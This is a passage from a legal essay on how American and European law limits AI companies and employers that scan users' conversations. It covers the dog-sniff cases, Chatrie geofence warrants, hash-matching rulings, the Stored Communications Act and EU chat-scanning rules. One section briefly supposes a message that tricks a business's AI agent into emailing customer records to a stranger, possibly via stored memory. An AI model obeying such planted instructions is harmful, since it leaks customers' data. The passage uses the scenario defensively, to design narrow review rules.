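Most triggers for AI monitoring come from software, and the closest comparison courts have considered at length is a dog trained to detect drugs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), agents at a New York airport took a passenger's suitcases because they suspected him of carrying drugs, and 90 minutes later a dog reacted to one of them. The Supreme Court said the sniff was not a search, because the suitcase stayed closed and the dog could reveal only whether it contained drugs. The Court still ruled for the passenger, because the agents had kept his luggage too long.

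The Court extended this reasoning in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). While one state trooper wrote a warning for speeding, another walked a dog around the car, though neither had any reason to suspect drugs. The dog reacted at the boot, and the troopers found marijuana inside. Justice Stevens wrote for six justices that a check that reveals only contraband doesn't invade any legitimate privacy, since nobody has a right to keep illegal drugs secret.

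Justice Souter, dissenting, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited false-positive rates from 7 to 60 per cent, according to *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2014 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. When a dog is wrong, officers open an innocent person's bag and see whatever is inside. Souter concluded that courts should treat the sniff as the first step of a search, because it leads officers to lawful belongings as well as drugs.

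He is right about what happens to the owner of the bag. The majority considered what the dog could reveal but not what officers would see when they acted on a false alert.

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) dealt with how to prove that a drug-detection dog is reliable. A dog named Aldo alerted to the door handle of a pickup truck, and his handler found ingredients for methamphetamine, which Aldo had not been trained to detect. Aldo later alerted to the same truck, and the handler found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong on the road, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Kagan wrote that controlled tests are usually better evidence, because on the road nobody learns what the dog missed, and a dog that alerts to an empty car may be smelling drugs that were there earlier. If a dog has passed such tests,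 or a genuine organisation has certified it, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause. The defendant can still challenge the quality of the training or argue that the handler cued the dog.

Kagan's preference for controlled tests makes sense for AI classifiers too, but such tests are weaker evidence for a classifier that reads language than for a dog that detects smells. Cocaine smells much the same in training as it does at the roadside, whereas users change their slang and may deliberately disguise what they mean. A classifier that does well on a test set of plain threats in English may do badly on Portuguese song lyrics. The company therefore needs field records as well as tests. It should also test again whenever it changes the model. The Court wasn't concerned that Aldo's certificate had expired by the time of the first stop, but an updated classifier may behave differently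 from the version that was tested.

### Is a classifier like a drug dog?

The *Harvard Law Review* note argues that the government could lawfully search large databases with a "crime-sniffing algorithm" if it met four conditions drawn from the dog-sniff cases. The government must have obtained the data legally, the software must recognise only illegal activity, no person may see private information until an alert amounts to probable cause, and false alerts must be rare.

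A narrow tool such as hash-matching comes fairly close to flagging only illegal material, but a language model that reads conversations does not, chiefly because it flags text based on its meaning. A dog trained to find cocaine reacts to a substance that is illegal in almost anyone's suitcase, whereas the sentence "I'm going to kill him on Friday" may be a real threat, a line from a novel or a remark about a chess game. Most of what a threat classifier flags is therefore lawful speech, and a reviewer has to read it to determine whether it is.

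The classifier also takes in far more information than a dog, because it has to read the words themselves, while a dog smells only the air that escapes from a closed bag. The note's own proposal would have kept the algorithm from reading the contents of emails. The classifier can also report far more than a dog, which can only react or not react.

Another difference the note recognises is that an algorithm might infer a person's sexual orientation or political group to decide whom to flag. The author argues that this matters less if no person sees the inference and the final alert is reliable. That isn't convincing, because an unseen inference can still determine whose conversations a person reads.

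In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court said that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", since officers can't know the result in advance. The dog-sniff cases can be reconciled with this because they rely on what a dog is *able* to reveal, which officers do know in advance. But if a government scanner reads everything, telling it to report only crimes would not exempt it from the Fourth Amendment.

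A company should treat a classifier's alert like a tip from an informant whose track record it knows. The alert can justify reading the flagged passage and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand it. The reviewer should read the rest of the account only if what they find in the passage justifies it.

### What people lose by handing data to a company

Until recently, the government had a strong argument that it needed no trigger to obtain data from a company. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A broad reading of it would cover nearly everything people do online.

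The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had used a court order, which requires less evidence than a warrant, to get records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to, including 127 days of records from one company. The Court ruled by five votes to four that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them because a phone creates them whenever it is on. The Court left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant.

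### *Chatrie*

That question arose from a robbery in May 2019, when a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras and witnesses showed that he had come from beside a nearby church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside an area at a given time. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

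The warrant covered a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union. It drew on Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The process had three steps.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle for one hour, without names | 19 | The warrant, by time and place |
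| 2 | Positions anywhere for two hours, without names | 9 | The officers |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | The officers |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. After the trial court refused to exclude the evidence, he pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal, and was sentenced to 141 months, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

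On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone. Justice Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far". The police could also choose their two hours from a complete record of everyone's movements. She thought this made the search more convenient for them but not much less intrusive.

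The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data, because Location History was optional and only about a third of account holders used it. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. She compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which users think of as their own even when Google stores them.

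Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through property law. He reasoned that the data belonged to Chatrie much as a car still belongs to someone who hands the keys to a valet.

Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Barrett each joined in part, called the decision pointless for Chatrie. Courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by relying in good faith on a warrant later found invalid. Google also moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, Alito thought Chatrie had knowingly shared two hours of movements around a public place. He asked why a phone's location should be protected when bank records, which can show a person's doctor, church and favourite bar, are not.

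That last question is the dissent's best point, and the majority doesn't fully answer it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* supports the ruling but concedes that the Court has not explained the difference. The more likely result, though, is that courts will apply the old bank cases more narrowly. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls *Chatrie* the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and says it sharply limits the third-party doctrine.

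### Did the warrant name anyone?

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, which must consider probable cause and particularity at each step.

Steps two and three are the easiest to criticise. The warrant told officers to "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing it with what they knew about the crime, but gave no criteria. In a separate opinion that Justice Sotomayor joined, Justice Jackson pointed out that the police first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Some of the data they received showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson would have held both steps unlawful because no judge had approved the police's choice of users.

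An AI company can easily make the same mistake. It may have a precise rule for when a reviewer can open a session, but let the reviewer decide when to move from that session to the user's whole history.

The more fundamental dispute is over step one, in which Google had to search 592 million accounts to find the phones in the area, though the police had no particular user in mind. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. (The defendants still lost, because the officers had acted in good faith.) Chatrie made a similar argument, comparing the process to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them may hold contraband.

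Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, argued in support of the government that a geofence warrant can be particular if it is narrow enough in time and space. He thought the warrant in this case met that standard at step one but said its validity at step two was unclear.

The two sides disagree about what the police searched. No geofence warrant could be particular if the search covered Google's whole database, but the description was quite precise if the search covered only the hour of data from one small circle. Kerr's view is better on step one, because the bank comparison exaggerates what happened to the other users. A clerk who opens every box sees what is inside, but nobody at Google or in the police learned anything about a user in Ohio whose phone was nowhere near Midlothian. The Fifth Circuit is still right that the government made a company run a check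 on everyone, and even a mild check of that kind needs limits.

The number of innocent people whose data reaches an investigator is a more useful measure. In Midlothian it was at least 16 of the 19, since the police got three names and charged only one person. It can be much higher when police ask who searched for a phrase. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026), the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had looked up the headquarters of the two main parties before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one as "grossly overbroad".

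### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

In September 2025, federal agents obtained a warrant to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. They knew only his online name, but he had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, described a prompt asking it to imagine Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*, and passed on the reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant described the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's responses, and ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's name, IP addresses and session history for April 2025. OpenAI complied.

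In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) judges the ChatGPT warrant properly limited, because the agents already had ample evidence against one person and the text was distinctive enough to make a mistake very unlikely. She contrasts this with asking Google for everyone who searched for the address of a house that later burned down, which might identify the arsonist but also party guests and a pizza driver.

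This case is nearly the reverse of *J.L.*, where the Miami caller gave the police a way to recognise someone but no good reason to suspect him. Here the agents already had strong reasons for suspicion, and the harmless prompt gave them a way to identify the man. A good trigger needs both a reason for suspicion and a way to recognise the suspect. A warrant for "everyone who asked ChatGPT about poison" would have neither, since most of those people are students, gardeners, worried parents and crime writers.

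Pfefferkorn worries about requests that identify users by their prompts. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and she asks how the company would apply this rule when a prompt matches many accounts, and whether it would fight a warrant aimed at people who had asked about a protest.

### What courts have said about chat records

As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The rulings so far mostly concern other questions, such as legal privilege.

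In February, Judge Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government regulators. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he also cited another ruling that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in such chats. In June, however, a New York state judge in a private lawsuit blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, which she treated as legal research (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

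The most direct test came the same month in *United States v. Kim*, a securities fraud case in Manhattan. Kim's defence asked Judge Schofield to quash a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad and covered the wrong dates. She ordered OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, Inner City Press (2026) reported. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that she then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

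Suarez and Mieczkowski think *Chatrie*, combined with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), now gives users a strong argument that the police need a warrant. In *Warshak*, a federal appeals court protected the contents of emails that a provider stores. A chat log fits Kagan's description of a personal journal at least as well as a map of someone's movements does. *Heppner* is a weak counterargument because it concerned privilege and was decided four months before the Supreme Court rejected the idea that using a company's service means giving up privacy from the government.

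In practice, police already seem to get warrants for chats. OpenAI requires a warrant before releasing content, though xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas (Stanford CIS, 2026). None of this stops a company from giving police a conversation voluntarily.

Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie warned that a court might find that users have less privacy when they rely on layers of agents and outside plug-ins, because many companies may see the data. *Chatrie* supports the opposite view, since a user who asks an agent to book a flight has not chosen to share data with five companies, just as a phone user has not chosen to share data with a phone mast.

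### Rewriting "suspicious behaviour"

Suppose the builders' merchant has a rule that staff may review the agent's activity "in the event of suspicious behaviour". Someone then sends a message that tricks the agent into emailing the customer list to a stranger. The rule would allow a review, but it would also allow a manager to read every message an employee had ever sent the agent. A particular version might read:

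> If the agent sends, or tries to send, customer records to an address not on the approved list, the duty security officer may read that session from one hour before the attempt until the agent stops. The officer may also search the previous seven days of logs for other transfers of the same records, but may not read those sessions. The review ends when the officer has found what caused the transfer, or after two working days. To read anything else, the officer must write down a new fact and get approval from a manager outside the security team.

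Anyone with the log can confirm the opening condition, and it points to a definite harm. It doesn't depend on whether the agent seemed odd or who was using it. If the merchant also wanted a classifier's alert to count, the rule should name the category, such as "attempt to obtain a password". It should also require the software to show the passage it relied on, because a user can't dispute a score of 0.93 alone.

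The limits on scope address the problem in *Entick*. The officer can read the session where the transfer happened but can search the others only for a particular set of records, so an employee's message about sick leave last Thursday stays unread.

The choices of one hour and seven days are judgements, and the merchant should be able to defend them. An hour is probably enough if the agent acts on each message as it arrives. If the agent has a long-term memory, the malicious instruction may have been stored there for weeks, and the officer will need to look further back. The last sentence of the rule allows this but requires a reason and a second person, which the Virginia warrant did not require at steps two and three.

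Without an end point, an investigation that has found nothing can continue indefinitely. The agents in *Place* had grounds to hold a suitcase briefly, but lost because they kept it for 90 minutes. If the officer can't explain the transfer within two days, the merchant can still suspend the agent or block the address without reading any more messages.

Rules for users' conversations need to be more flexible, because a reviewer can't judge a violent sentence without its context. A rule could let the reviewer read the flagged conversation in full, and open earlier ones only if that conversation mentions a real person, place or plan.

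A good security officer will sometimes notice a pattern that no rule covers, as McFadden did in Cleveland. The merchant can allow for this by letting an officer open a session on other grounds if the officer first writes down the specific facts and a colleague agrees that they justify opening it. The facts must be written down first because almost any search looks reasonable once it has found something.

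## Which laws limit a private company that scans its users?

American constitutional law places almost no limit on a company that scans its users on its own initiative. It does set limits when the police open what the company found, or when the government pushes the company to scan. European law treats the scan itself as an interference with users' rights, even if no official asked for it, and requires the scan to be proportionate.

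### A damaged package

The American rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder. They called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent without a warrant took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine.

The Supreme Court upheld the agent's actions. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private parties, so the employees were free to look. The agent could then open the bags because he learned nothing from doing so that the employees hadn't already learned. The chemical test didn't count as a search either, because, like a dog's sniff, it could reveal only whether the powder was illegal.

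The rule therefore applies only if the first search was really private and the police do not go beyond it. Both conditions are harder to apply when software does the first search.

### What has a company seen if only its software looked?

Most of the case law concerns child abuse images. Google's staff view and classify such images, and its software then looks for users' files with the same hash, or digital fingerprint. Google sends matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Often nobody at either organisation has opened the user's file.

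In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at NCMEC opened the email and all four images. In an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least the government's agent, because federal law gives it special duties and powers. The court also held that the analyst went beyond AOL's search, since AOL knew nothing about the other three images or the text of the email.

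In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered the harder case of a file that did match. Google's software had matched four email attachments, and a San Diego officer was the first person to look at them. He did so without a warrant, then described the images in detail when he applied for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home. The court ruled against the government. Google's label gave only a general category, while the officer saw exactly what the images showed. Google's employees had viewed copies that came from other people, but never Wilson's own files.

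The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) reached the same conclusion. According to Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*, the court thought a hash match might well give police probable cause, but that they should have used it to get a warrant. The court also held that Google's terms of service did not remove the user's constitutional protection.

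The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The court reasoned that two files with the same hash are the same file, so an officer who opens a matched file only confirms what a Google employee learned from an identical copy. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already taken this view, but the Fourth Circuit sided with the Second and Ninth against it earlier in 2026. Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*, which advises police officers, describes the Fourth Circuit as treating a digital file like a locked filing cabinet.

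Three weeks after *Brillhart*, the D.C. Circuit declined to take a side in *United States v. Johnson* (2026). Google had sent 19 automated reports about Johnson's account, covering about 220 files, and a detective opened three or four of them. A prosecutor then advised the detective to get a warrant before viewing the rest. A magistrate agreed that he had probable cause but refused to sign the warrant, saying he didn't need one.

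| Court and case | Did officials go beyond the company's search? | Did the evidence survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, *Ackerman* | Yes | Yes, in a later ruling |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* | Yes | No |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* | Yes | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* | No | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* | Not decided | Yes |

Courts often accept a defendant's argument but still rule against the defendant, usually because the officers acted in good faith. The stricter rule mainly affects what police do in later cases, and it burdens them little because the match itself will usually justify a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit has the better account of how much an officer learns from an exact match, but that account doesn't extend far beyond exact matches.

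### From matched images to flagged chats

The software in *Johnson* could also flag slightly altered videos. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match. A classifier that flags a threatening sentence is even less like a hash match, because no employee has ever reviewed an identical conversation. If an AI company forwarded a chat that only its software had scanned, the police would have a weak argument for opening it without a warrant, even in courts that apply the rule to hash matches.

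The argument that police need no warrant becomes strong once a company reviewer has read the chat. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff reportedly judged the messages before anyone called the police, so under *Jacobsen* the deputies could probably read the same messages without a warrant. Human review protects users from the software's mistakes, but it also gives the police lawful access to whatever the reviewer read.

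A company's review of one conversation shouldn't let police search the rest of the user's history without a warrant. A company that attaches the whole history to a report about one conversation is in AOL's position in *Ackerman*, because nobody has examined most of what it sends. Prosecutors might respond with an older decision, cited by the Eleventh Circuit, in which a private search of one box on a shrink-wrapped pallet justified opening the other twelve. But those boxes shared a single shipping manifest, whereas a user's conversations about a divorce, a tax return and a revenge fantasy are connected only by a login. A company can avoid the problem by sending only what its reviewer read.

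### Why American law orders reports but not searches

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that has actual knowledge of child abuse images on its service must report them to NCMEC. The section does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the images. In 2020 Google alone made 547,875 reports, all from searches the law did not require.

This child-protection law helps to protect prosecutions by not requiring companies to scan. If Congress ordered the scan, Google would probably be acting for the government, like the railways in *Skinner*, and there would be no private search for the police to repeat. Every defendant could then argue that the government had searched his account, and everyone else's, without a warrant or any suspicion.

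A statute that ordered AI providers to scan would have the same problem, though its chances in court would depend on what providers had to look for. The government could use the dog-sniff cases to defend compulsory hash-matching, but not compulsory scanning by a language model that reads every conversation for signs of violence. Courts might still admit the evidence from the first prosecutions, because in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) the Supreme Court let police rely in good faith on a statute that a court later struck down. Later defendants would have a better chance of excluding such evidence.

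Congress could also pressure companies to scan without requiring it, for instance by granting immunity from lawsuits only to those that scan. That pressure might make the search governmental, as government encouragement did for the optional tests in *Skinner*. A legislator who wants usable evidence therefore has a reason to let companies decide whether to scan and to regulate what happens afterwards, such as how long they keep flagged material and what they must tell users.

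### Emergencies

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the content of users' messages. Section 2702 lists the exceptions, including one for reports to NCMEC. The emergency exception lets a provider give content to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

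The exception permits disclosure but never requires it, and no judge approves the decision beforehand. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in immediate danger, but in 2002 Congress removed the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. The imminence test that OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge account was therefore stricter than the wording of the American statute, which still requires some urgency.

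The Act's definition of a government body covers only American ones. That may be why OpenAI took the case of the Brazilian farmer to the FBI.

Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure over serious harm to property, which the emergency exception does not cover. To report a planned arson of an empty warehouse, Anthropic would need another exception, most likely the user's consent, which would have to come from its terms. A further exception covers evidence of crime that a provider obtained "inadvertently", but it fits poorly when the company built software to look for threats.

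All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is uncertain. Congress wrote it for email and rented computer storage. Material that a customer sends for storage or processing may not be protected if the provider has the right to access it for other purposes, and AI companies often reserve such rights, for example to train models. If the Act doesn't apply, the company's own privacy policy may be the main limit on voluntary disclosure.

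Emergency disclosures get little outside oversight. The Act requires the attorney general to report to Congress on those the Justice Department receives, including those in investigations that ended without charges, but it imposes no such duty on a county sheriff.

### Are large technology companies already state agents?

David Gray, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thinks courts have drawn the line between private and government searches in the wrong place. In *Is Google a State Agent?* (2024), he argues that many powerful technology companies already count as government agents under existing doctrine, so the Fourth Amendment should apply to their surveillance.

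His argument starts from *Skinner*, where the Court said the government's encouragement, endorsement and participation were enough to bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. Courts also consider whether officials knew of a search in advance, wanted to share its results or removed legal obstacles to it. Someone who reports to the police regularly is more likely to count as a government agent than someone who does it once.

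Gray then sorts companies by how close they are to the government. Some act under a legal duty. Mobile networks, for example, must be able to locate every phone for emergency calls, and some telephone companies must keep call records for at least 18 months. Others have partnerships with the police. The rest collect data knowing that officials routinely ask for it.

Gray doesn't think Google would need a warrant each time it analyses a user's data, because most corporate surveillance isn't aimed at ordinary crime control. Courts would instead balance the company's interests against users' privacy and public safety, and require safeguards suited to each technology.

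To decide whether a private search counts as a government search, several appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and accepted it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or to serve its own ends. Google has its own reasons to remove child abuse images, and the Eleventh Circuit mentions the legal and reputational risks that illegal material creates for such companies. Regulation alone doesn't make a company's actions the government's either. The Supreme Court held in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) that a heavily regulated electricity company was still private. Even the courts that ruled for defendants in the hash-matching cases accepted that Google's own scan was private and objected instead to what officials opened.

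The category of state agent would also be hard to limit. A supermarket films its customers, knows the police will ask for the footage after a robbery, and hands it over every time. If that makes the supermarket a state agent, so is almost any business with a camera. Companies might also report less to avoid being treated as state agents.

Gray's argument is strongest for data that the law compels companies to collect and weakest for scans that a company designed for its own purposes. § 2258A weakens it further for those scans, because Congress expressly declined to require the search. AI companies fall somewhere in between. OpenAI writes its own criteria, but its more than 200 referrals in three months make it a regular source for the police, and a court could reasonably ask how much of its scanning serves them.

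Gray goes further in *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Sabine Gless and Helena Whalen-Bridge. He argues that nothing in the amendment's text or history confines it to the government. Even if courts agreed, he notes, a person could challenge a search only by showing that it affected them personally. Any user could meet that test for a universal scan of messages, but hardly any could show that a reviewer had read theirs.

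### Europe asks whether the scan is proportionate

In the European Union, the question of who is a state agent matters much less. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data, and EU legislation applies those protections directly to companies. Even voluntary scanning by a provider interferes with the rights of all its users, including those whose messages contain nothing illegal, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which allows message scanning for child abuse. The interference is lawful only if it has a basis in legislation, leaves the core of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

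The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also limits what governments can demand. Article 8 forbids them to impose a general obligation on providers to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for illegal activity. Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Like § 2258A, it creates a duty to report but not to search, though it differs in covering threats of violence. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable. If it does, the outcome of a European version of the Tumbler Ridge case would depend on whether OpenAI's reviewers had suspected such a crime. If they had, the company would have been required to tell the police.

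### Bulk data and air passengers

The EU's Court of Justice has worked out what proportionality means for mass surveillance mostly in cases about governments. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court ruled that governments may not require this to fight crime, even serious crime. They may require it for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable, provided a court or independent body can review the decision.

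France also had software look for suspicious patterns in everyone's connection data. The Court allowed this analysis only under a similar threat, and a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. Collecting one individual's data in real time requires a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism. The Court treated the automated analysis as an interference in itself, even before anyone read the data and whatever happened to it later, whereas an American court might ask whether any human had learned something private.

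The screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) is closer to a safety scan. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to national police units, which compare them with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. States may use it only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and they may not apply it to all flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat. After six months, they must stop storing the data of passengers who have shown no sign of risk.

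The Court was troubled by the error rate. According to European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated check turned out to be of no interest when an official reviewed the match. That is somewhat worse than the San Clemente checkpoint, where about one referred car in five carried someone deportable. The judges did not strike down the system for this, but they relied heavily on the human check that follows each match. Officials must apply clear, objective criteria in that check and prefer its result to the software's.

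The directive required the profiles to be "pre-determined". The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they flagged a passenger, which makes it hard for the passenger to challenge the result.

That ruling concerns police units, so it doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic directly. A typical safety classifier would satisfy part of it, because its parameters stay fixed until engineers release a new version. It would do worse on opacity, because engineers may know which version flagged a conversation but be unable to explain why.

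### Message scanning in late 2026

Since December 2020, EU privacy law has covered messaging apps and web-based email, so providers have needed special permission to scan private messages for child abuse. A temporary permission lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the EU institutions couldn't agree to extend it. EU governments adopted a replacement in July (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026), and it runs until 3 April 2028.

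The gap of more than three months alarmed supporters of scanning. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had expressed grave concerns beforehand, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement from the largest group in the European Parliament, put the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day. The EPP Group is a party to the dispute, and its figure counts reports rather than victims or offenders. The number of investigations that police could not open during those months would be better evidence of what scanning achieves.

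The new permission has conditions that AI companies could copy:

- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to work out the substance of a message.
- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Known images can go straight through.
- Providers must delete data about a suspected case within 12 months at most.
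- They must tell users clearly that they scan, and publish the error rates of each technology every year.

The regulation excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. It also doesn't seem to cover chatbots, since it applies to services that carry messages between people. Chatbots fall under the EU's general data protection law, which also requires a legal basis and proportionate processing. Still, current AI monitoring looks loose by the regulation's standards. A language model that checks whether a user is planning violence has to interpret the substance of the conversation, and Anthropic can keep flagged text for twice the regulation's 12-month limit.

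The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed it in May 2022, and critics call it "Chat Control". Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the national governments and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed at suspects. Rudl (2026) adds in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament insists on a judge's permission. The dispute is largely over whether monitoring should be suspicionless or triggered.

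EU governments also disagree about what providers may scan for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine countries want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Some others would allow only known images. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but the German Bar Association warns that a recent proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection for these messages. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

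In early December the two sides had no deal and were due to meet again on 8 December. One idea under discussion was to keep voluntary scanning and add broader search orders. According to Reuter, a spokesman for the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft objected that having both mass surveillance and targeted measures is no compromise when the question is which to have. In an argument central to the difference from American law, the bar association's president said that surveillance without cause doesn't become acceptable because a company does it voluntarily.

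He is right that the user loses the same privacy either way. But a voluntary scan leaves users some choice of provider, and the company can end it without waiting for a new law. These are reasons to judge it less harshly, though they matter little when Google, Meta and Microsoft all scan.

### When the employer reads the session

An employer that gives its staff an AI agent can usually read what they ask it to do. The US Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). A California police department gave its officers pagers with a monthly character limit. Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding his, and a lieutenant told him that nobody would read his messages if he paid the extra charges. The chief later obtained two months of transcripts to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Most of Quon's on-duty messages were personal, and some were sexual.

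The Court ruled unanimously for the city. It assumed that Quon could expect some privacy but found the search reasonable because the department had a genuine work-related purpose and read only a sample of his messages. The investigator had also removed the messages Quon sent off duty. The justices chose not to set a broad rule about privacy in new technology.

Quon could bring a constitutional claim only because his employer was the government. A private American firm such as the builders' merchant is limited mainly by statutes and contracts, which generally let it read messages on its own systems. A few states, including New York, require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. Getting transcripts from an outside provider can be riskier. In Quon's case, a lower court held that the pager company had broken the Stored Communications Act by giving transcripts to the city, which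 paid for the service but had neither sent nor received the messages.

European employees have more protection, even against private employers. In *Barbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked a sales engineer to set up a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. It banned personal use, recorded his messages for about a week and dismissed him. Its 45-page transcript of them included exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a treaty separate from the EU's Charter, ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The judges held that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They found that Romania's courts had not properly examined whether the company warned him that it might read his messages, or why it needed to read them.

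National courts must now ask whether the employer gave advance notice, how much it read and for how long, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the consequences were for the employee, and what safeguards applied. The merchant's payee rule does well on these questions. Reading every employee's sessions for a month to see who wastes time would do badly, even if the staff handbook bans personal use.

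The merchant should also expect staff to tell the agent private things for work reasons. If an employee asks it to rearrange deliveries around a hospital appointment, the log will contain medical information even though the employee has broken no rule. The notice to staff should therefore say that the firm keeps whole sessions and explain who may open them and on what grounds, so that the employee can leave the hospital out of the request.

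## How much harm does each design catch, and how many innocent people does it flag?

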